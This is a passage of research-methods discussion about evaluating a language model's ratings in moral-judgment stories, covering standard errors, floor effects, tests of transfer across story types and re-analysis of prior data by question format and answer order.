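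Some interaction will appear by chance. If repeated ratings of the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the interaction would have a standard error of about 0.36 for one story and 0.10 for the average of 12 stories. The true uncertainty would be larger if wording mattered more in some stories than in others, so researchers should analyse the results story by story instead of treating every session as independent evidence.

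Researchers should also avoid stories with ratings near the bottom of the scale. A change in wording can lower only the higher ratings because the others have no room to fall. The effect of knowledge would then seem weaker, even if how the model judged ignorance had not changed.

The same experiment could test transfer by comparing the shifts for patients, drivers, employees and relatives. Asking for decisions instead of ratings in a separate group of sessions would test whether the two agree. Sauter and Schirmer may already have some of the data for a similar analysis, because they varied the question format and answer order but published only averages across those variations. Publishing the shift for each combination would show how much the effect of a relative or a suffering hostage depends on how the question is asked.
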